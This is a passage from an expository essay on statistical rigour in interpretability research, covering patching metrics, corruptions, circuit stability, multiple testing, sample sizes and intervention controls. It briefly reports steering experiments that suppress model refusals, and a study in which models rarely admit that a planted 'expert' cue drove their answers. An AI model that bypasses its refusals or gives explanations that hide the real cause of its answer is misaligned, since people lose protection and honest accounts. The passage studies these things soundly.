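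The results differ because a probability does not rise in proportion to a logit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit. This can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

A probability also cannot fall below zero, so using it as the metric can hide components that make the correct answer less likely. GPT-2 Small has two such heads on the indirect-object task. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average effect, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it. With a stronger corruption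 that replaced every name, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads under either corruption.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it also rises when a patch weakens the wrong answer merely by damaging the model. A plan can guard against this by requiring both the logit for "Paris" and the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" to rise. They advise against relying on accuracy during exploration, because many components contribute to an answer and few can change it alone. Accuracy may suit a confirmatory test, where they expect all reasonable metrics to agree.

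Later results support this expectation only for mild interventions. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee scored the digit network with three metrics. When each unit had at most a 20 per cent chance of being swapped, the metrics' confidence intervals overlapped. At 50 per cent, fidelity was 0.674 using agreement on the predicted digit and 0.578 using a score based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The intervals did not overlap, and with a threshold of 0.60 the result would have passed on the first metric and failed on the second.

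If answers are longer than one token, researchers must also choose how to score them. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models that process images read values from bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Scoring only the first token would treat 125 and 150 as the same answer if both began with a token for "1". The study also specifies its patching direction and window sizes, and does not clip recovery values. It reports that no example had a gap below 0.000001 between the clean and corrupted scores. That rules out division by zero, but a gap well above 0.000001 could still be small enough to produce an extreme recovery value.

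### The corrupted prompt

Researchers commonly corrupt a prompt either by replacing the key words with similar ones, as in the landmark experiment, or by adding random numbers (Gaussian noise) to the vectors that represent those words. Meng and colleagues used noise in a 2022 study and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hard to see with word replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, word replacement gave the sharper result.

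Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's machinery as well as removing information. On normal indirect-object sentences, the heads that copy the correct name gave it 58 per cent of their attention on average. Word replacement, which swapped the names, preserved this pattern with the roles reversed. After noise, the heads gave 26 per cent of their attention to one name and 21 per cent to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally direct this attention, recovery of the logit difference was 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise. They call this evidence tentative, but recommend word replacement wherever the task allows it.

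The choice of which word to corrupt also affects the results. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name revealed at most one of the three heads that copy the correct name. When the other two names were corrupted instead, almost every combination of method and metric found all three. Patching isolates what differs between the two prompts, so if both name a world leader and ask for a country, it won't find the components that recognise political leaders in general.

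Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts during exploration and, for confirmation, a wide range of prompts that vary every factor in the hypothesis. The safest way to set the corruption in advance is to store the prompt pairs themselves, because a description such as "matched names" would still let a researcher generate new pairs.

### Patching direction and layer windows

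The two patching directions can identify different components because one tests sufficiency and the other necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the score for "Prize". Restoring activations one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects both words. Corrupting them one at a time identifies both words, the head and the neuron.

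Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration, but more recent studies patch in both directions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chooses between short-term and long-term options. It patches 160 prompt pairs from short to long and from long to short, and analyses the two directions separately because the model may not represent them symmetrically.

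*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with the option of paying to consult an expert, then patched activations between versions of the same question with different costs or wording. It counted an effect only if patches in both directions moved the model's preference as predicted. Of 36 comparisons, 18 met this condition.

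Researchers also choose how many layers to patch at once. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers and compared the peak effect with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, respectively. The larger effect may be real, because neighbouring layers may perform a step together that none can perform alone. But it supports a claim about the whole window, so researchers can't count it as evidence if their plan specified a single layer.

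### How much a circuit depends on the prompts

Automatic circuit discovery adds another source of variation. It scores each connection between components (an edge) by its average effect over a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, measured how much the resulting circuits change with the prompts and settings.

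They began with the effects of individual edges in GPT-2 Small. When they intervened on each edge directly, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. An average can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the average, a mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5 per cent of the average. But a search uses these averages to select edges, and a small change in an average can move an edge across the cutoff.

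Méloux and colleagues then ran full searches on three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing prompts at random from the existing set, with repeats allowed. They repeated the search on each of 100 such samples and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

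| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average share of inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generators | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 20 edges each with an index of 0.561 would share about 14 edges. Surprisingly, new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in meaning than to sampling noise. Another possible reason is that a bootstrap sample omits about 37 per cent of the original prompts on average and repeats others, so it has less variety than a new set of the same size.

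The search settings had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the task of choosing a later year, one version gave a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only 3 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs. On the indirect-object task, the lowest index was 0.071, for circuits of 6 and 9 edges with one in common. Those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, so neither was a good explanation of it.

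The strength of the corruption also mattered. When Méloux and colleagues varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 Small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. A plan that specifies "Gaussian noise" without an amplitude therefore leaves an important choice open.

If the claim is about one particular circuit, the researcher should fix its list of edges and test that list on new prompts, without repeating the search. If the claim is that a method reliably finds the same circuit, the researcher should test the overlap between the circuits it finds. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. The index weights all edges equally, so it can understate the stability of a circuit whose important edges stay the same while minor ones vary.

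### Forking paths and multiple tests

Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 64 per cent.

Tests in interpretability are rarely independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and two metrics applied to the same output tend to rise and fall together. If the 20 tests formed four independent groups of five, and the tests within each group always agreed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 per cent. If all 20 always agreed, it would be 5 per cent. Researchers seldom know the correlations well enough to calculate the true figure.

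Correcting for the number of tests does not help when the data influence which test a researcher runs, a problem statisticians call forking paths. A researcher who finds the logit difference noisy on the test prompts and switches to probability has run only one test, so a correction for multiple tests would change nothing. Fixing the metric before the test solves the problem because the data can no longer affect which metric is used.

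When a plan includes several tests, the researcher can correct for them. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so if the rate is 5 per cent and there are 20 tests, each must meet a level of 0.25 per cent. This works however the tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap. The slightly less strict Holm correction orders the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The smallest of the 20 p-values must be at most 5 per cent divided by 20, the next at most 5 per cent divided by 19, and so on until one fails.

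You and colleagues applied the Holm correction to 72 tests, one for each direction of their 36 comparisons, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0007 for any effect to pass. They calculated each p-value by randomly reversing the signs of the effects on individual questions 2,000 times and counting how often the average was as large as the real one. Under the usual convention, the smallest p-value this can produce is 1 in 2,001, or 0.0005. With only 1,000 reversals, the minimum would have been about 0.001, so no effect could have passed, however large. A plan that relies on random reversals has to include enough of them for the smallest possible p-value to pass the correction.

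### Splitting the data and choosing a layer

Picking the best layer in a sweep overestimates its effect, sometimes by enough to look like a finding. If no layer has any effect and chance moves each layer's average recovery by about 0.05 in either direction, the best of 32 independent layers will show a recovery of about 0.10.

A researcher who has to choose between several candidates can divide the exploratory data into a development split and a selection split. The researcher uses the development split to write the code, try out metrics and prompts, and draw up a short list of layers and strengths, then uses the selection split to compare the candidates on that list and choose one by a rule set beforehand. Only that candidate goes on to the test split. In a small project, the researcher can merge the development and selection splits but must keep the test split separate, because an effect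 that appears during selection can vanish on the test split, as a later section shows.

You et al. used 128 questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark, to select layers and predict the sign of each effect. They scanned eight layers at three positions in the prompt, then fixed one layer at each of two positions. The test used 512 questions from a different benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and included a second version of the task with new wording, costs and expert accuracy. An effect that depended on the selection questions would have been unlikely to pass.

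Related examples must stay in the same split. If two prompts differ only in the order of the answer options, putting one in the selection split and the other in the test split means testing on material the researcher has already seen. The two prompts also do not count as independent tests. You et al. presented every question with the answer options in two orders and kept each pair together in the analysis.

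They ranked the layers by the size of the patching effect on the selection questions. This is statistically sound because the test questions are new, but a successful test then shows only that the intervention works in at least one layer. Choosing the layer by another criterion allows a stronger claim. In the sentiment study, the researcher could choose the layer where a probe reads sentiment most accurately. The test would then check the prediction that the model uses sentiment at the layer where it is easiest to read. This prediction could easily fail. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, found that locating a decision did not show whether they could change it.

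Choosing the layer by how well the intervention works also tends to favour layers near the output, where a direction may raise the score for "positive" directly without affecting how the model represents sentiment. You et al. excluded the last tenth of the network's layers at the position where the model answers.

The model's design can also rule out some layers. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, one of the models You and colleagues tested, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse information that earlier layers computed for attention. From a certain depth, the model no longer uses the states at earlier positions in the prompt, so a researcher who chose in advance to patch those states at such a layer would be certain to find no effect on the answer.

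### Steering strength

A steering effect measured at one strength can be misleading, particularly when researchers compare two settings. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the independent researcher Lucas Pinto asked whether steering works equally well in chat and in agents, which work through tasks over several turns and call tools. An earlier study by Pinto had used the gain ratio:

T = Δ(agent) / Δ(chat)

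Δ is the change in behaviour that steering causes at a given strength. A ratio above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies steering, and a ratio below 1 suggests that the setting weakens it.

The newer study measured the effect at many steering strengths (doses) and fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting. The midpoint of each curve is the EC50, a pharmacology term for the dose that produces half of the full effect. Pinto then compared the two midpoints. If the agent's midpoint is lower, less steering produces half of the full effect in the agent.

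Pinto could score five cases in four models. "Induce" cases tried to produce a behaviour, and "bypass" cases tried to suppress refusals.

| Case | Gain ratio at one dose | Gain ratio at another dose | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 0.067 | 1.108 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 3.877 | 0.590 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 2.011 | 0.905 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
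| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 2.607 | 0.873 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 10.050 | 0.835 | 33.0 | 20.6 |

In all five cases, the agent setting seemed to amplify steering at one dose and weaken it at another. A researcher free to choose the dose after seeing the results could have reported either effect.

Suppose, for example, that steering follows the same S-shaped curve in both settings, but reaches half of its full effect at a dose of 10 in chat and 6 in the agent. At a dose of 4, chat shows 2.5 per cent of the full effect and the agent 16.5 per cent, a gain ratio of 6.6. At a dose of 20, both are close to their maximum and the ratio is 1.05. If the agent's maximum were also 10 per cent lower, the ratio at 20 would be 0.95. The choice of dose alone would then determine whether the direction looked much stronger or slightly weaker in the agent than in chat.

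Different curves can also give nearly the same ratio. Llama had a gain ratio of 1.00 at a dose of 9, and the Qwen2.5-7B induce case had a ratio of 1.04 at a dose of 53, even though Llama needed more steering in the agent than in chat and Qwen needed much less. Averaging over doses does not solve the problem. For Llama, the ratio based on the area under each curve was 0.966 and the ratio at the highest dose was 1.108. These are on opposite sides of 1, and both confidence intervals excluded 1.

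To fit a curve, Pinto required at least five doses per setting, with the highest at least four times the lowest and some on either side of the midpoint. Only one of the 25 sets of doses in the earlier study's data met these conditions. Pinto also excluded cases whose midpoints lay above the dose at which the real direction's effect stopped differing from that of random directions. In one excluded case, Pinto steered the OLMo agent to induce a behaviour, and the measured response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the model's output became incoherent. The fitted curves put the agent's midpoint 20.4 above chat's, whereas the doses at which the responses first reached one half put it 3.6 below.

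The half-maximal dose also has limits. Its units differ between models, so Pinto also compares midpoints as ratios. Its value depends on the type of curve, and changing the type altered the difference between midpoints by a factor of up to three, although the sign was much more stable. For Llama, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero when Pinto removed the highest doses under a preregistered rule. The study has a single author, and two of its predictions about the gain ratio failed. The finding that the gain ratio depends on dose is more secure, because Pinto recalculated the ratio with the earlier study's code.

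If the claim concerns a single intervention strength, the researcher can choose it on the selection split and fix it before the test. It could be, for example, the lowest strength that reaches a recovery of 0.50 while at least 95 per cent of outputs remain coherent. If the claim compares settings or models, the plan should fix a range of strengths and the type of curve, and base the decision on the whole curve.

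### How many tests to run

The number of tests needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size without any assumption about how the scores vary.

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, according to which a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1 in k chance of reaching k times its average. Let Y₁ to Yₙ be independent scores with true average θ, and let ε be the largest acceptable error. For any positive number s, applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of s times the total error gives:

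P(sample average − θ ≥ ε) ≤ E[exp(s Σ(Yᵢ − θ))] / exp(snε)

Because the scores are independent, the expectation on the right is the product of n expectations. By Hoeffding's lemma, each is at most exp(s²/8) when scores lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound applies to errors in the other direction, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2exp(−2nε²).

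If δ is the error rate the researcher will accept, the requirement is 2exp(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an estimate within ±0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, δ and ε are both 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 737.8, so the study needs 738 tests. Reducing the error to ±0.025 raises this to 2,952 tests, and reducing it to ±0.01 raises it to 18,445. Correcting for several estimates increases the number per estimate much less. Twenty estimates within ±0.05 require 1,337 tests each under a Bonferroni correction.

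The sample size in the formula is the number of independent draws from the population the claim covers. Running ten patches on each of 74 prompts gives 740 results, but if results from the same prompt tend to agree, they provide less information than one result from each of 740 prompts.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the unclipped recovery in the sentiment study, because the score has no fixed limits. Asiaee notes that ordinary intervals based on the normal distribution can be useful when the sample is large and its size is fixed in advance. The required number of review pairs is then about (1.96 × σ / ε)², where σ is the standard deviation of recovery in the exploratory data and ε is the margin of error. If σ is 0.4, a margin of ±0.05 requires 246 pairs. This estimate can be too low if the exploratory reviews miss rare extreme cases. A later section covers power, which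 determines whether the sample is also large enough to detect the effect of interest.

### Checking results before the end

The guarantee behind the figure of 738 holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance and looks at the results once. A researcher who checks after every 100 tests and stops once the result is favourable has several chances to get a false positive. With an ordinary 5 per cent test, five evenly spaced looks raise the false-positive rate to about 14 per cent, and ten raise it to about 19 per cent. Hoeffding intervals are wider than most, so repeated looks usually raise the error rate by less, but the stated guarantee no longer holds.

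If the researcher wants to look at the results only a few times, the plan can divide the error rate among those looks. With five looks at 1 per cent each, a margin of ±0.05 at the last look requires 1,060 tests, and the researcher may stop at any of the five.

A confidence sequence allows unlimited looks. It is a series of intervals, one after each test, built so that all of them contain the true value with at least 95 per cent probability. The simple construction in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the interval after test n its own error rate:

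δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The sum of 1/n² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so these error rates add up to exactly δ however long the study continues. Putting δₙ into Hoeffding's formula gives the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval:

bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n))

After 738 tests this distance is 0.109, compared with 0.05 for a single planned look. Reaching ±0.05 takes about 4,170 tests.

The lower end of the simpler interval for the three heads in GPT-2 Small fell just short of 0.90 because the interval came from a confidence sequence, which is wider than an interval for a single look at a fixed sample size. If Asiaee had committed to 2,000 tests and looked once, Hoeffding's formula would have given ±0.030 and a lower end of 0.934, so the claim would have passed on the same data.

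The tighter interval in that experiment came from a method based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the average isn't m. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where Y is the new score and λ is a stake chosen from earlier results. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject every value of m for which the gambler has reached 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval.

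When scores vary little, the betting method rules out wrong values quickly, so its interval shrinks faster. It confirmed a recovery of at least 0.90 for the three heads after 110 tests, while the simpler sequence had not done so after 2,000. Across Asiaee's experiments, the betting method typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

The method of computing the interval is therefore another choice to fix before the test. In one comparison of two reduced digit networks on the same inputs and swaps, the estimated difference was −0.033. The margin was ±0.067 with the simpler method, too wide to decide between the networks, and ±0.016 with the betting method, narrow enough to favour one of them. Both methods are valid, but a researcher who computes both intervals and reports the more convenient one loses the protection that either method would have given.

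## Controls that an effect must beat

A confidence interval wholly above zero makes chance an unlikely explanation for an effect, but other explanations remain. For example, patching the activation for "Eiffel Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum adds information about Paris. It also replaces the original activation with one from a different prompt, shifts the activation by some distance, and may leave it poorly matched to the surrounding words. Any of these changes could affect the score.

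A control intervention copies the real one but leaves out the information that the claim is about. The evidence for the claim is then the difference:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

No control matches an intervention in everything except the property being tested, so researchers need to know what each kind of control holds fixed and what it lets vary. The controls below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

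### Random directions of equal size

For steering, the simplest control is a random vector with the same length as the steering vector, added at the same layer and position. It tests whether any vector of that length would have had the same effect.

Size matters because steering vectors can be far larger than the changes that occur naturally in a model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested function vectors, which are steering directions made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They gave each model ten examples of a task, such as English words with Spanish translations, but shuffled the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They added the function vector at one layer and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer rose. A score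 of 1 means that this preference rose as much, on average, as it did when they copied in the states from an unshuffled prompt at every remaining layer.

The function vector was 77 times as long as the typical change in state between shuffled and unshuffled prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, and 26 times as long in Llama-3.1-8B. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to the length of that typical change, its effect fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. They also compared the full-length vector with four other directions of the same length on 64 new prompts per model.

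| Direction added | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| A random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |
| A function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| The natural change on the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| The average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |

Zero was the wrong baseline in both models. In Qwen, the interval for the random direction's effect was 0.09 to 0.27, so a researcher who tested only against zero would have concluded that a random direction helps restore the past tense. In Llama, the random direction had a negative effect, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.17.

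The random direction was also too weak a control. Qwen's function vector had three times the effect of the random direction, but a vector built for a different task did at least as well as the function vector. This counts against the function vector because the other vector carries information about the wrong task. The two natural changes also succeeded, but they carry information about the right task, so their success is not evidence against it. Llama's effect held up in all four comparisons. But the vector that produced it was 26 times larger than the natural change, so the effect does not show that the unsteered model uses that direction.

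### Directions matched to activation covariance

A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others. A purely random direction is spread evenly across all of them, so it lies mostly along directions where the activations vary little, and later layers may not respond to it.

To make a control that is harder to beat, a researcher measures how the activations at the chosen site vary together (their covariance), draws a random direction from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scales it to length one. Such a direction tends to point where the activations normally vary, so the control tests whether any typical direction at that site would move the output. It does not account for anything that the procedure for fitting the real direction contributes.

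### Matched random components

Claims about attention heads or connections need random components as controls. When Shi and colleagues compared circuits with random ones, how hard the control was to beat depended on the size of the random circuits. The difficulty also depends on how closely the random components resemble the candidate's in kind.

Shih and colleagues identified four attention connections through which a fine-tuned model updates a stored value. Cutting all four lowered a score of about 0.78 by 0.532. They then cut 1,000 random sets of four drawn from the same 32 candidate connections. The median loss was 0.055, and the identified set ranked at the 99.6th percentile. When they required the random sets to contain the same mix of connection types, the median loss rose to 0.093 and the identified set fell to the 99.0th percentile. At least one random set did more damage than the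 identified set, so the result supports a claim that these four connections are unusually important, but not that they are the most important four.

Random components matched on size and type may still differ from the tested component in general importance. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, so removing them will damage almost any score. To rule out this explanation, the researcher would need random components that matter as much as the tested one for unrelated text.

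### Donors that carry a different value

A stricter control for patching is to take the replacement activation from a second donor run in which the variable has a different value. Both patches replace the same activations at the same positions, so any effect they share does not depend on the variable's value.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), a workshop paper, used random heads as a control in a study of three-word patterns whose third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Given only the first two words and no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed ABA 1 per cent of the time and ABB 8 per cent. Wessel then took the outputs of 16 circuit heads, out of the model's 208 heads, from runs with ten examples and patched them in, which raised the figures to 56 and 73 per cent. With random heads from outside the circuit, the ABA figure stayed below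 1 per cent.

The comparison between donors is stronger evidence than the comparison with random heads, because it changes only the donor's rule and keeps the prompt and the heads the same. The model tended to repeat the first word of the two-word prompt when the donor had seen ABA examples, and the second word when the donor had seen ABB examples.

Two donors can still differ in more than the variable of interest. An ABA donor is about to produce the first word, so the patch might carry that word instead of the rule. Wessel found that patching only the nine heads that retrieve the answer gave 18 per cent on ABA, well short of 56. Another test used donors with the same rule but entirely different words, and patched only the heads thought to carry the rule. In Llama-3.1-8B these donors gave 36 per cent, almost as much as the 39 per cent from donors with matching words. They kept 73 per cent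 of the effect in Gemma and about half in Qwen3-4B, so some of the effect in those models depended on the words.

When a variable has known consequences, a researcher can test the edit more directly. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a state through a sequence of moves, including a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal value for this bit without changing the visible text, then checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited value. It did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits in random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

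A control that edits the same number of dimensions can still make a smaller edit. A fixed change projected onto 16 random dimensions out of the model's 3,584 keeps only about 7 per cent of its length, so a control made this way could fail simply because it is small. Another test avoids this problem by keeping the edited state the same and changing the next move. The model's output changed to match, with gaps of 57 and 68 percentage points between the right continuation and the alternative. Edit size cannot explain this result because the edited value was the same in both cases.

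### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

A fitted direction depends on the examples, layer and formula used to fit it, as well as on the variable. To separate these influences, a researcher scrambles the labels, fits a new direction by the same procedure, and uses it in the same intervention. This controls for the whole fitting procedure, unlike a covariance-matched direction, which isn't produced by that procedure.

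Scrambling can change more than intended. The shuffled labels may pair up in ways the real labels did not, and the real and shuffled directions may produce edits of different sizes even when both have length one. The shuffled direction may also keep some of the information scrambling was meant to remove, as one of the results below suggests.

### Randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time without correcting for the number of tests. The analysis identified places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures.

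*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, recommends the equivalent check for neural networks. The researcher applies the complete method to networks with the same architecture but random weights. They have learned nothing, so any explanation the method finds in them is false. If T is a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and the researcher tests B randomised networks, the p-value is:

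p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 is just enough for a test at the 5 per cent level. With 100 networks, it is 0.0099.

The paper's experiments test probes. In one, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat this control only in the middle layers. The control measures what training added. The paper warns that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is present in the word vectors at the input and survives a pass through random layers.

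Researchers can also randomise only part of a network to test what training added to that part. In a test of whether Pythia-160m represents the locations of places, they kept the input vectors intact and randomised only the later layers. The input vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38 per cent, which the trained model clearly exceeded by its final layers.

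The paper reports no new experiments on causal methods. It cites exhaustive studies of small models that found many incompatible explanations, even in random networks. It also cites a proof that existing methods for matching a network to a simpler algorithm can, in general, also succeed on random networks. Patching is harder to test with a random network, because a network with random weights has no real preference for "Paris" over "Rome". The gap between its clean and corrupted scores would be close to zero, so recovering that gap would mean little. Randomising one block, or rotating the activations at one layer, would often be a more useful control.

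A trained network differs from a random one in everything it has learned, so beating this control does not show which learned feature caused an effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison a low bar for this reason. Its simplest example is a model that copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does one containing only B, so comparing their scores with those of random networks cannot decide between them. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the full model output 1, while the circuit containing only B wrongly predicts 0.

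### A planted cue

In the preprint *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) built a decision rule around several of these controls. The study tested whether a model explaining its own answer draws on what actually caused the answer or makes up a plausible reason from the answer alone. To introduce a known cause, Eftekharizadeh began each multiple-choice question with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option.

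Over 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate at which models chose the named option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B, from baselines near 22 per cent. When asked why they had chosen it, the models attributed the answer to the cue in 1.75, 6.43 and 0.43 per cent of explanations respectively. These low rates do not establish whether the models used the cue while explaining their answers, because a model could use it without mentioning it.

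Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models for the cue's influence on the explanation. The study held the answer fixed at X and compared the cue with one that named a different wrong option, X′. It tested three kinds of evidence, each with its own control.

The first criterion was that the effect be concentrated in a few components. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 components with the largest effects recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components did. On a separate subset of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0. The effect was also 0.57 times its own spread, below the required 2.0. The random components matched the 24 in layer and type but not in general importance, which Eftekharizadeh argues is the main rival explanation.

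The second was transport, which meant patching states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. On 40 development questions, this moved the explanation's first-word probabilities by 0.194 of the distance that changing the cue would have moved them. A fifth of the full effect looks like good evidence. But a donor with the other cue moved them by 0.189. Eftekharizadeh splits such results into two parts:

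generic part = (effect of donor X + effect of donor X′) / 2

cue-specific part = (effect of donor X′ − effect of donor X) / 2

Here the generic part of the effect is 0.1915 and the cue-specific part is −0.0025, about 1 per cent as large in magnitude. This happened because the patch matched states by position in the prompt, so it put states from the cue's words onto words in the question.

Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length and repeated the test. The difference between donors was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). A sham donor, in which the expert recommended an option that did not exist, produced a generic effect of −0.053 and a cue-specific effect of almost zero. The transport test ended there, under a stopping rule fixed in advance.

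The third kind of evidence was a direction that represents the cue, and it went on to the final test. For each question i, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the state h under one cue from the state under the other, which removes whatever the question itself contributes:

hᵢ(X′) − hᵢ(X) = β(X′) − β(X) + error

A least-squares fit gives one vector β for each option letter. The direction v from X to X′ is the difference between their vectors, scaled to length one. Eftekharizadeh fitted the directions on four fifths of the questions, applied them to the rest, and chose the layer where they best predicted the differences on development questions, without looking at any intervention results.

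Two edits, erasing and replacing, changed the state at the end of the question. Erasing removed the part of the state along v, and replacing set that part to its value under the other cue. The effect is again a fraction of the effect of changing the cue itself. Eftekharizadeh had named the generated text as the main outcome, but the edits changed it in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, so the decision rule used the probabilities of the explanation's first word.

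### The frozen rule

Each edit had two controls, a covariance-matched direction and a direction fitted to shuffled labels. A model met the criterion only if three conditions held together:

1. The 95 per cent interval for the cue direction's effect excludes zero.
2. The control's effect, as a share of the cue direction's effect, is below 0.50 at the upper end of its 95 per cent interval.
3. The interval for the control's own effect lies within ±0.10.

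The second condition limits the share of the effect that can come from a direction with no information about the cue. At a share of 0.50, half of the apparent effect would be unrelated to the cue. The condition uses the upper end of the share's interval, so a low but imprecise estimate does not pass.

The third condition exists because a share becomes unstable when the effect it is measured against is close to zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.00004, and the controls' effects were 23 to 124 times as large. Such ratios are almost meaningless, so the rule requires researchers to check the first condition before interpreting the second.

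The third condition held in every comparison, so it had no influence. The largest average control effect in the first three models was 0.0055, far inside ±0.10. The rule also set no minimum for the real effect, so an effect thousands of times smaller than that of changing the cue could pass if the sample was large enough to distinguish it from zero.

### Results by model

Eftekharizadeh analysed each test split once, with three sets of random controls. Each set involved two controls and two edits, giving 12 comparisons per model. Eftekharizadeh later added Llama-3.2-1B under the same rule.

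| Model | Variation in cue differences that the directions explain | Effect of erasing (95% interval) | Effect of replacing (95% interval) | Comparisons that met condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94% | 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | −0.0002 (−0.0007 to 0.0003) | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | −0.00001 (−0.00015 to 0.00013) | 0.00012 (0.00001 to 0.00022) | 2 of 12 |
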